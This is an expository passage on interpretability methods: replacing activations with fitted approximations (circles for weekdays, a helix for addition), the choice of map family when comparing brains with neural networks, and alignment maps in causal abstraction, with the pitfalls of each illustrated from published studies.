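For copying, the network's vector is close to a code for position from the left. The score for "both positions" is higher, but this scheme can imitate either one-sided scheme, so it should do at least as well. Sorting doesn't depend on the order of the input, and all six schemes passed. Each can imitate the scheme without order by giving every role the same vector. The simplest explanation is that the network discarded the order, but the scores alone do not favor that explanation.

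The researchers also tested four networks that turn sentences into vectors. They trained classifiers on the original vectors and then ran them on the approximations. For judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, approximations that left out word order did about as well as the others. Word order and structure mattered more when the classifier had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, for one network, the classifier gave the same answer as it did for the original vectors 76 percent of the time when the approximation included tree positions, and 58 percent when it left out word order. This version of the test is weaker because the researchers trained the classifiers themselves, so the results show what those classifiers use rather than what the original network uses.

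Failure can also mean that the right scheme was not tested. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) describes a network trained on SCAN, a task that involves translating simple commands into sequences of actions. No hand-designed role scheme exceeded 44 percent substitution accuracy, but a scheme learned from the network's vectors reached about 95 percent. A learned scheme is harder to interpret, though, because someone still has to work out what its roles mean.

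### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models use circular representations of weekdays and months. They prompted Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with phrases such as "Two days from Monday is". Pairing seven days with seven durations gave 49 prompts, and pairing twelve months with twelve durations gave 144. Mistral answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

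The hypothesis gives day number α the coordinates

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

If Monday is day 0, it lies at (1, 0) and Wednesday lies at (−0.22, 0.97). Adding two days is a turn of 103 degrees, and the week starts over after a full turn.

Engels and colleagues took the activation at the word for the day and kept the five directions in which it varied most (its first five principal components). They fitted a linear map from these to the circle, which is a decoding model, and inverted it to predict activations from a point on the circle. To replace Monday with Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's point in the circle's plane and set everything outside that plane to its average over all prompts. If the language model uses the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday" should shift from Wednesday to Sunday.

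The researchers measured the shift in logits, the scores the model gives to possible next words. In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the new day. It usually had a larger effect than copying in only the five principal components. That comparison favors the circle because the researchers left the rest of the activation unchanged when they copied the components. Any information about the original day left there could shift the answer back toward the original one.

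They also wrote in points inside and outside the circle, at 100 angles and various distances from the center. The model's answers suggested that it uses the angle to determine the day. The activations for "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than those for Monday itself did, and those for "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday, which supports the order of the days.

### Finding the answer in the residuals

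The principal components did not show how the models represent the answer, so Engels and colleagues used an encoding model, in a method they call "explanation via regression". They predict the activations from interpretable functions of the input, then examine the residuals, the part of the activations that the regression leaves unexplained. If the residuals show a pattern, they add a function that describes it and fit the regression again.

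For the day prompts, they used one yes-or-no feature for each day and each duration to predict Mistral's layer 25 activations at the last word of the prompt. They then subtracted the predictions from the actual activations. The two main directions of the residuals showed a clear circle, ordered by the answer. The circle had been hidden because the day and the duration also affect these activations.

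To help locate the computation, the researchers applied the same regression to attention heads, which move information between words, and then added features for the answer. For one head in layer 18, the added features raised R² only from 0.95 to 0.96, so the head passed on the day and the duration but hardly anything specific to the answer. For one in layer 28, they raised R² from 0.39 to 0.73. Chance would have raised it only to about 0.49, even if the researchers scored the regression on the same 49 prompts they fitted it to.

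This is evidence that the later activations contain the answer in a circular format. The replacement tests concerned the day or month named in the question, so they do not show that the model uses the second circle to produce its answer.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied replacement to both the inputs and the answer of an addition. They studied three language models adding whole numbers from 0 to 99 and did most of the detailed analysis on GPT-J, which answered 80.5 percent of the problems correctly.

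Their encoding model predicts the activation for a number a from nine features. One is a itself, and the others are the pairs

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The pair for T = 10 depends only on the last digit, so it is (−0.31, −0.95) for 7, 17 and 27. For T = 2, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and the sine is always 0. A single circle combined with a straight line forms a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalized helix.

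Suppose the original problem is 23 + 45. The researchers would run the model on a different problem, such as 61 + 45, overwrite the activation at "61" with the helix's prediction for 23, and measure how much the logit of 68 rises. They averaged this increase over 100 pairs of problems and compared the helix with the real activation, nine principal components, and a polynomial of the same size. The table gives each method's logit increase at the layer where it worked best, for addition and five other tasks.

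| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restored 86 percent of the effect of the real activation, compared with 73 percent for the principal components. Nine principal components explain at least as much variance in the activations they were fitted to as any other nine-dimensional linear fit. The helix therefore preserved more of the behavior without explaining more of the variance, so comparing R² could not have shown its advantage.

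Several controls support the result. The helix still did better than the principal components on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect. Removing the helix's directions from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activation, so the remaining directions were not enough alone.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also show that a fit with a high R² can be too imprecise for arithmetic. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997. When they added numbers by their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20 percent of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough to give the wrong number.

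A helix for a + b also had a strong effect at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In some layers of GPT-J, the helix's nine features did better than 27 principal components. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which may also add numbers in other ways.

### How replacement can mislead

The replacement activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces. Suppose two units in a layer both equal a variable that is either 1 or −1, and the next layer reads the first unit unless it is exactly 0, in which case it reads the second. In ordinary use, the first unit is never 0, so the network never uses the second. A researcher who sets the first unit to its average, 0, and the second to its predicted value will get correct answers, but only because the replacement activated a pathway that is otherwise idle.

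Engels and colleagues set the rest of the activation to its average because a model may have backup pathways that carry the original day and oppose the change. Their result shows that the circle is sufficient when the other directions are neutral, but not that the model normally relies on it alone. An approximation can also have a larger effect than the activation it stands for. In the remainder task in the table, the helix raised the correct answer's logit by 1.11, while the real activation raised it by only 0.98.

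Leaving the rest of the activation in place creates the opposite problem, because the residual may carry the computation. In the network with the easy and hard variables, a researcher could replace only the first unit with a prediction from the easy variable. The network would still answer both questions correctly, because the second unit's real activation would supply the hard variable. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the whole activation at the number, so no residual remained there to carry the computation. In their multiplication task, the helix restored only 66 percent of the effect, which shows that it lacked something the model used. Some doubt also remains about how well the behavior survived, because an average increase in logits does not show how often the correct answer ranked first.

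Replacing the real activations with predicted ones does not solve the feature fallacy either, because any invertible mixture of the helix's nine features gives the same predictions. Testing on new numbers rules out a model with one yes-or-no feature per number, but other shapes can still score almost as well as the helix. For addition, removing the helix's straight-line feature and keeping only its circles lowered the score from 7.21 to 6.83.

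For days of the week, Engels and colleagues found that a plane derived from a sparse autoencoder worked almost as well in layer 8 as the one they had fitted directly. The average logit difference between the original and the new answer was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the fitted one, where a lower number means a stronger shift to the new answer. When they used the same planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked (−2.32) but the fitted one had no useful effect (0.03), so success in one layer was a poor guide to which plane the model uses more generally.

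Even a correct shape leaves the algorithm open. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining the angles of their circles, perhaps with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b).

They could not isolate this step in GPT-J. Small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, are known to use at least two algorithms on circular representations, so finding the circles does not show which algorithm a network uses.

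## How flexible the map between two systems may be

The features of an encoding model can be recorded activity from another system. Researchers predict a brain region from a layer of an artificial network, one person's brain from another's, or one network from another. They have to choose the map family, which is the set of functions allowed to map the source system's activity onto that of the target, the system being predicted. This choice determines which differences between the systems count. If any function in the family turns the source's activity into the target's, the target counts as fully predictable, however much the two differ in other ways.

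### From matched units to nonlinear maps

One-to-one matching is the strictest family of maps in common use. It pairs each unit of one system with a different unit of the other, making the paired units' activity profiles as similar as possible. It ignores only the order of the units, which is usually arbitrary, but it requires both systems to have the same number of units.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by allowing a unit to divide its match among several partners. Their distance is

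d = √( min Σ P_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖² ),

where x_i and y_j are activity profiles from the two systems, and P_ij ≥ 0 is the strength of the match between them. The minimum is over all ways of assigning these strengths such that the units of each system share a total of 1 equally. With two units in one system and three in the other, each of the two gives out 1/2 and each of the three receives 1/3.

Soft matching requires every unit in both systems to find partners, which keeps a wide network layer from looking similar to almost anything. Suppose systems X and Y have three units each, with unrelated profiles, and system Z contains all six units. If each unit of X could pick its best partner in Z, the similarity between X and Z would be 1, and the same would hold for Y. Soft matching gives Z a correlation of only 0.5 with X and with Y.

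The next family of maps allows any rotation or reflection of the activity space. The earlier populations B, in which every value had its own unit, and C, in which every value had a mixture of four units, are rotations of each other, so a map in this family can match them exactly, whereas the best one-to-one pairing of their units removes only half of the squared distance that unrelated profiles would have. RSA belongs here too. It fits no map, but with fixed RDMs it compares distances between patterns, which rotations leave unchanged.

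Linear regression lets each target unit be any weighted sum of the source units. Population A's units all respond in proportion to the value, and linear regression predicts them perfectly from population B, although the two populations have different geometries. Linear regression from A to B explains only 33 percent of the variance in B. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear network could predict each population perfectly from the other, since all their responses depend only on the value.

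| Map family | Differences it ignores | Differences it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | The order of the units | Any difference in the units' activity profiles |
| Soft matching | The order and number of units | Which profiles occur, and how common each is |
| Rotation | How features are distributed among units | The distances between activity patterns |
| Linear regression | Also the strength of features, and any features that only the source has | Target features that no weighted sum of source units provides |
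| Nonlinear network | Also the format of the information | Information that the source lacks |

### Do individual units matter?

Matching units is informative only if separate systems have similar units. To test whether they do, Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one image network's activations from their original axes toward random ones, while measuring the soft matching correlation with another network. The correlation fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This held for networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or training images.

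The axes of separately trained networks therefore agree more than chance would predict, which RSA could not have shown. This may be because a network applies its nonlinear activation function to each unit separately, so rotating a layer before that step changes what the network computes. The agreement is also evidence, independent of any single regression, that a network's units are not arbitrary axes.

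Khosla and Williams then compared four image networks with fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs. Linear regression gave similar scores across networks and visual pathways. Under soft matching, convolutional networks fit the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than transformers did, and all four networks fit that pathway better than two others. Khosla and Williams consider these results closer to what researchers would expect, but agreement with expectations is weak evidence that a measure is right. Matching individual units to voxels is also hard to interpret, because each voxel pools signals from many neurons.

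### Predicting well and telling mechanisms apart

Results like these suggest a trade-off. A flexible map predicts brain activity well, but it may do so equally well from networks that work quite differently. Making the map stricter rules out more networks, but it may also rule out a good one because its units do not correspond to those of the particular brain under study.

The concern about linear maps has some support. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that category-selective units in artificial networks lack the stable response profiles of category-selective brain regions. Linear combinations of network features still predict the responses of those regions, and the selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

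A good linear prediction may also depend on a small part of the network. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, predicted three sets of brain recordings from several language models. They looked for the directions in each layer that best predicted the recordings, and found that 1 to 3 percent of the layer's dimensions were enough for full performance, an average of 20 dimensions in one dataset. When they instead used the directions in which the activations varied most, they usually needed hundreds. The encoding score gives no evidence that the remaining directions correspond to anything in the brain, though they might, since noisy recordings of a limited set of words can reveal only so many dimensions.

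### The inter-animal transform class

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the map family by comparing real subjects with each other. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps neural responses between subjects as accurately as possible. A network should then be comparable to a brain under these same functions. If people's brains differ by more than a reordering of units, it would be unfair to require a network to match a brain one-to-one.

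The researchers could not search all possible families, so they tested familiar ones for two properties. A good family should predict a brain area accurately from the same area in another subject, and it should keep different areas apart. They combined the two in a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and b the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. Made-up numbers show how a family can fail by being either too strict or too flexible.

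| Map family | Same area (a) | Different areas (b) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Suitable | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Too flexible | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

### Undoing the activation function

Thobani and colleagues began with simulated subjects, for which they could record every unit. These were copies of AlexNet that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training images. Each unit added up its inputs and applied the softplus function,

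softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ),

which is always positive, like a firing rate. The researchers also added noise resembling that of neurons. They fitted the maps on 80 percent of the responses to 10,000 images and tested them on the rest.

Linear regression predicted one network's intermediate layers from another's only moderately well, but the inputs to the activation function were close to linearly related between networks at every layer. The activation function made the networks' responses less similar, and the next layer's weighted sums made them more similar again, an effect Thobani and colleagues call "zippering".

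For example, suppose a unit in one network receives inputs of −2, 0 and 2, and a unit in another network receives 2, 0 and −2. The inputs are exactly linearly related, but after softplus the responses are about 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the first network and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 in the second. The best straight line from one set of responses to the other explains only 78 percent of the variance.

The remedy is to invert softplus with ln(eʸ − 1), fit a linear map between the two networks' recovered inputs, and apply softplus again. This "zippering transform" predicted the other network's responses substantially better than linear regression. A seven-layer nonlinear network trained on a million response patterns did not do much better, so the transform's accuracy was probably close to the best possible.

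The zippering transform also had the highest specificity, as measured by the silhouette score. Soft matching scored lower than linear regression because it underestimated the similarity between the same layers of different networks. It even rated layers 2 and 3 as less similar than layers 2 and 4. The seven-layer network overestimated the similarity between different layers, so it scored below the zippering transform but slightly above linear regression. A flexible map can thus lose some specificity and still do at least as well as a stricter map of the wrong form.

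### Mice and people

The exact activation function of real neurons is unknown, so Thobani and colleagues used an approximate version of the transform. This version makes the source responses closer to normally distributed, fits a linear map, and then applies an exponential function. They tested it on recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice. The mice saw 118 stimuli, and the researchers averaged the responses over 50 trials.

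Soft matching was the least accurate way to predict each mouse's responses from those of the other mice combined. Linear regression was substantially more accurate, and the approximate zippering transform was more accurate still. Soft matching also had lower specificity than the other two. The activation function therefore seems to affect comparisons between real brains too, although the study used only 118 stimuli, which is few for fitting such maps.

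The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas. Ridge regression had the highest accuracy and specificity, and its scores followed the order of the visual areas better than those of soft matching did. The zippering transform came close to ridge regression in accuracy but did not exceed it, perhaps because averaging within voxels hides the effect of the activation function. Regressions that favored having few nonzero weights were stricter than ridge regression but less accurate and less specific.

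These results are good evidence that a stricter map is not always better at telling mechanisms apart. The evidence against very flexible maps is narrower. It comes only from the simulated networks, because 1,000 photographs provided too little data to train the seven-layer network on human responses.

Thobani and colleagues call one family of maps stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. Permutations are therefore stricter than linear maps, but linear maps and zippering transforms do not contain each other, so neither counts as stricter under this definition. There may also be several smallest families that predict equally well. Khosla and Williams found that separate networks partly agree on their axes, so Thobani and colleagues expect a class stricter than the full zippering transform, but more flexible than soft matching, to come closer to the true one. They suggest a zippering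 transform with limits on how its linear step can mix units, but they have not tested it.

### Predicting in both directions

When two brains are compared, the choice of which one to predict from the other is arbitrary, so Thobani and colleagues argue that comparisons between a network and a brain should also run in both directions. Population B predicted population A perfectly, but A explained only a third of B's activity. If B were a network and A a brain region, the usual test, which predicts the brain from the network, would give a perfect score even though most of the network's activity had no counterpart in the region.

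Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, looked for this asymmetry by using neurons in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex to predict the units of image networks. The stimuli were 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, and 300 more in styles such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that explained about 50 percent of the variance in neural responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict, whereas maps between monkeys were symmetric.

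In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) call the units that neurons predict well "common" and the others "unique". They report that the best-predicted units also better predicted how accurately people and monkeys told objects apart (p < 0.05). This makes the distinction less likely to be just a product of the regression, but it does not show that the brain lacks what the unique units represent.

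One objection is that electrodes record only a small sample of IT neurons, while the researcher can record every unit in a network. A unit might look unpredictable because the neurons that share its information were not in the sample. The symmetry between monkeys does not fully answer this objection, because two small samples of similar brains should predict each other about equally well. A more informative test would compare how well one monkey's neurons predict another monkey's neurons and network units, using samples of the same size. Noise in the source neurons also makes network units harder to predict, and Thobani and colleagues note that their correction accounts only for noise in the target.

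Dimensionality affects the reverse score as well. A system whose units all follow one variable is easy to predict from anything that contains that variable. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained image networks with a penalty that concentrated the variance of one layer in fewer dimensions. They compared that layer with 168 recording sites in macaque IT, using responses to 3,200 images, and combined the two directions in the score

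2FR / (F + R),

where F is the variance that the network explains in the neurons, and R the variance that the neurons explain in the network. R rose from 12 to 29 percent, and the combined score rose from about 20 to 31 percent.

These averages imply a larger loss in F than the modest one Kostousov and colleagues describe. The original scores imply an F of at least 44 percent, while a combined score of 31 percent with an R of 29 percent implies an F of about 33 percent. The network became easier to predict partly by becoming simpler, and it explained less of the brain activity. A high reverse score is therefore good evidence of similarity only if the forward score is also high.

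Thobani and colleagues compared image networks with human fMRI data. Some of the networks were trained with a spatial constraint that made neighboring units respond similarly, as neighboring neurons in visual cortex often do. These networks scored about the same as ordinary ones when ridge regression predicted the brain from the network, but those with an intermediate constraint scored much higher when it predicted the network from the brain. The constraint may have reduced the number of independent dimensions, which would make these networks easier to predict whether or not they resemble the brain. However, soft matching also gave the same networks higher scores, so prediction from brain to network is not the only evidence for them.

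In the mouse data, stricter maps separated candidate networks better when the researchers predicted brain activity from the networks, while flexible maps separated them better when the researchers predicted the networks from brain activity. When the researchers averaged the two directions, both kinds of map separated the networks about equally well.

### Rotations between people and regressions from networks

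In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) compared rotation with ridge regression on fMRI data from eight people. They compressed each person's responses into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that stays similar when the person sees the same photograph again. They then mapped other people's embeddings, or the final layers of four artificial networks, into each person's embedding space. The network layers and embeddings had different numbers of dimensions, so the maps from networks were "semi-orthogonal", which extends rotation to such cases.

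The table shows how often the mapped pattern was closest to the person's embedding of the right photograph, out of 515 photographs the researchers had not used for fitting.

| Source | Rotation or semi-orthogonal map | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| DINOv2 | 24% | 51% |
| CLIP | 23% | 44% |
| ViT AugReg | 29% | 41% |
| all-MiniLM (a text network) | 8% | 11% |

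The extra freedom of ridge regression hardly helped between people, but it helped a lot for three of the networks. By the standard of Thobani and colleagues, rotation would be the better family for these embeddings, and ridge regression would make the networks look more brain-like than they are. Even with ridge regression, every network scored far below another person, although the networks had an advantage in fitting. The researchers fitted the networks' maps to each person's own training images, but fitted the maps between people to at most 485 shared photographs.

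The same procedure produced every person's embedding and may have removed differences in feature strength that would have required a linear map, so the result does not show that brains are rotations of one another. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the procedure's contribution from the brain's. Identifying photographs is also an easy test of geometry. The RDMs of two people's embeddings correlated at only 0.63 on average, and noise probably explains some of the shortfall from 1, but not necessarily all of it. Thobani and colleagues worked with voxels instead of embeddings, so their preference for ridge regression does not conflict with this result.

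### Research goals and the choice of population

Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2022 that the choice of map family should depend on the research goal. On this view, an engineer who wants to predict how a brain region will respond to new images can use whichever map predicts best. A researcher who wants to know whether a downstream neuron could read a variable needs a linear map. One who wants to know whether individual neurons resemble individual units has to match neurons to units.

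Thobani and colleagues reply that predicting responses and identifying mechanisms do not have to conflict, because the same family of maps did best at both in their simulation. This is a good reason to test for a trade-off before accepting one. But their measure of specificity is designed to tell brain areas or network layers apart. A researcher who wants to know whether two areas contain the same information would not want the map to separate them just because they arrange that information differently. The inter-animal transform class is therefore better suited to testing whether a network could pass for a typical subject than to making every kind of comparison.

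Even for that purpose, someone has to choose the population. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sets a similar standard, that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another, and this standard depends on the same choice. A population of healthy adults may need a stricter family of maps than one that also includes children or other species. Covering more variation generally requires a more flexible family, which lets more networks pass as members of the population.

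The choice of population is more arbitrary for artificial networks. A map between identical copies of one network needs no flexibility, while maps between networks with different activation functions would need more than one version of the zippering transform. Thobani and colleagues varied only the starting weights and the order of the training images, and they question whether this resembles the variation between brains. A researcher studying a single language model would first have to train or select other models to compare it with, and justify treating them as members of the same population.

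## Alignment maps in causal abstraction

The choice of map family also affects whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm. An algorithm has several variables connected by steps, so a researcher needs a map between the network's activations and all the variables. In causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing the activations that stand for a variable affects the output in the same way as changing the variable.

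### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an algorithm with four binary digits as input and two internal variables. B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and the output is 1 if B₁ = B₂. They pair it with a small network whose first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

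h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is zero only if the first two digits are equal, and h₃ + h₄ is zero only if the last two are. The later layers output 1 if both sums are zero or both are positive.

An interchange intervention tests whether h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copies h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run, and then runs the later layers. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm by replacing B₁'s value on the base input with its value on the source input.

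| | Digits | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | B₁ | B₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with B₁ from the source | | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network and the algorithm both change their output to 1, although the output for each original input was 0. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree, is 100 percent here. If the researcher had matched B₁ with h₁ alone, it would be 69 percent over all pairs of inputs.

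In larger networks, a variable rarely has its own units. If a network stored (h₁ + h₃)/√2 and (h₁ − h₃)/√2 instead of h₁ and h₃, both units would mix information about B₁ and B₂. An alignment map, φ, is an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, so that some coordinates represent B₁, some represent B₂ and the rest represent nothing in the algorithm. To swap B₁, the researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, copies B₁'s coordinates from source to base, and applies φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations the network can use. In this example, a rotation would be enough for φ.

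Researchers usually find the alignment map φ by distributed alignment search. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust φ until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, then measure IIA on new swaps. φ is therefore fitted to the same kind of output that it is later scored on, whereas an encoding model is fitted only to activations, so the network's output can provide an independent test of it.

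### A map for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
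3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second if they compute with unlimited precision. Some language models may violate the third because they cannot produce certain words.

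The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Suppose a layer has three coordinates, one assigned to B₁, one to B₂ and one to neither. Since the inputs are countable, the researcher can number them and let φ map the activations for input 7 to (7, 7, 7) and those for input 12 to (12, 12, 12). Each coordinate then identifies the input, which determines the values of B₁ and B₂. If no coordinates are swapped, φ⁻¹ restores the original activations and the network gives its usual, correct answer.

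Swapping B₁ from input 12 into input 7 gives (12, 7, 7), which no input produces by itself. The researcher works out what the algorithm would output with B₁ from input 12 and B₂ from input 7, and defines φ⁻¹ to send (12, 7, 7) to some unused activations that make the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. There are uncountably many of them and only countably many swaps, so some always remain unused.

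The map therefore contains the algorithm's output for every swap, and a perfect IIA gives no information about how the network solves the task. But the theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that training on a limited number of swaps would find it. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting.

### High scores from random networks

To see what training finds in practice, they compared three families of maps: selections of individual units, rotations (including reflections), and invertible neural networks of varying size. Their first task, hierarchical equality, resembles the example above but replaces each digit with a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99 percent accurate.

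The apparent location of the variables depended on the map family. With rotations, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would usually suggest that the two equalities are represented early and are harder to find later. With the nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. With the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80 percent even for a network with random weights, in the best of five runs.

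The maps could not fit one candidate algorithm, which copied the first list of numbers and did the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed at around 50 percent for all three families. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 swaps reached over 99 percent on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55 percent even on its training data. The network had kept all the inputs distinct, so the map was probably too small to store that many answers.

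The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100 percent IIA for randomly initialized models of every size.

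The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest nonlinear map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotations may also have helped solve the task.

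In these experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random model. The trained model still had perfect IIA with a nonlinear map and fairly high IIA with a rotation. The map for the random model had probably learned rules for particular names.

But testing on new inputs does not always reveal that a map is too flexible. In the equality task, the test inputs were new random numbers, and the random network still scored over 80 percent. The map could not have memorized these numbers, so it probably learned to do part of the comparison itself. Using a powerful nonlinear classifier on the retina has the same problem.

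Linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but if nonlinear maps are allowed, there is no principled limit on how complex they can be. Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma".

### Linear maps that connect unrelated features

Restricting φ to linear maps rules out the construction in the proof, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also give misleading results. English verbs agree with their subject's number, not its gender. Suppose one unit in a language model records gender, with −0.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman", but has no effect on the verb. A second unit is −1 for singular subjects, and the model uses a plural verb only if this unit is above zero.

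Copying the first unit from "woman" to "man" correctly leaves the verb singular. But a linear alignment map could use these two coordinates:

gender, and number − 2 × gender.

For "man", the two coordinates are −0.5 and −1 − 2 × (−0.5) = 0. If the researcher changes the first coordinate to 0.5 and keeps the second at 0, the number unit has to rise to 1, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The map created this apparent connection between gender and the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

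For any linear map with one swapped coordinate, the new activations are

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction that reads the variable and w is the direction in which the swap changes the activations. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2). Apart from the requirement that r · w = 1, a linear map can choose them freely, so it can read one feature and write another.

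Under a rotation, r and w must be the same, but this does not fully prevent the problem, because a rotation can still use a direction halfway between gender and number. In the example, this would raise the number unit by at most 0.5, which is not enough to change the verb. But if the gender values were −2 and 2, the number unit would rise by 2 and the verb would become plural.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that linear maps can produce parasite features whenever one direction separates the inputs into two classes, another controls the output, and

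gap / spread > (m + t) / 2d.

Here, t is how far the activations must go along the controlling direction to determine the output, gap is the smallest distance between any input's activations and that threshold, and m is the largest distance of any input from the midpoint along this direction. Along the separating direction, spread is the largest difference within a class, and each class is at least d from the midpoint. The condition ensures that a swap between classes can be large enough to change the output without normal variation within a class changing it. A similar theorem for rotations requires the classes to be far apart, because a rotation cannot amplify the difference between them.

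The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answer before the swap, though the theorem does not state this. The assumption is needed because the proof shows only that a swap within a class leaves the output unchanged. A model that adds correctly satisfies the assumption, but an English model does not already choose verbs by gender, so the proof does not cover the agreement task.

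The researchers used maps that were only slightly more flexible than rotations, adding an unconstrained linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. Because an agreement prompt has several grammatical continuations, they measured how much a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form relative to the original one. In Pythia 1B, these maps made gender control the verb more strongly than rotations did. In Qwen2 1.5B, swaps in the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, against about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the maps multiplied the odds by about 12 and rotations by about 13, so rotations did at least as well.

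It is implausible that gender controls verb number, but the second task tested a plausible hypothesis, that a model adding two-digit numbers represents whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. If so, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, which solved over 99 percent of these problems, rotations had failed to align such a variable, but the more flexible maps aligned it well.

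To check whether this alignment was genuine, the researchers trained maps to make the same variable change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. All the maps worked at least 96.6 percent of the time. Since they worked even for changes that a carry from the units cannot produce, such as adding 3, the high accuracy for 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

The researchers also varied the activations across the two-dimensional plane used by the map. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one direction, but moving the activations in a perpendicular direction changed the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

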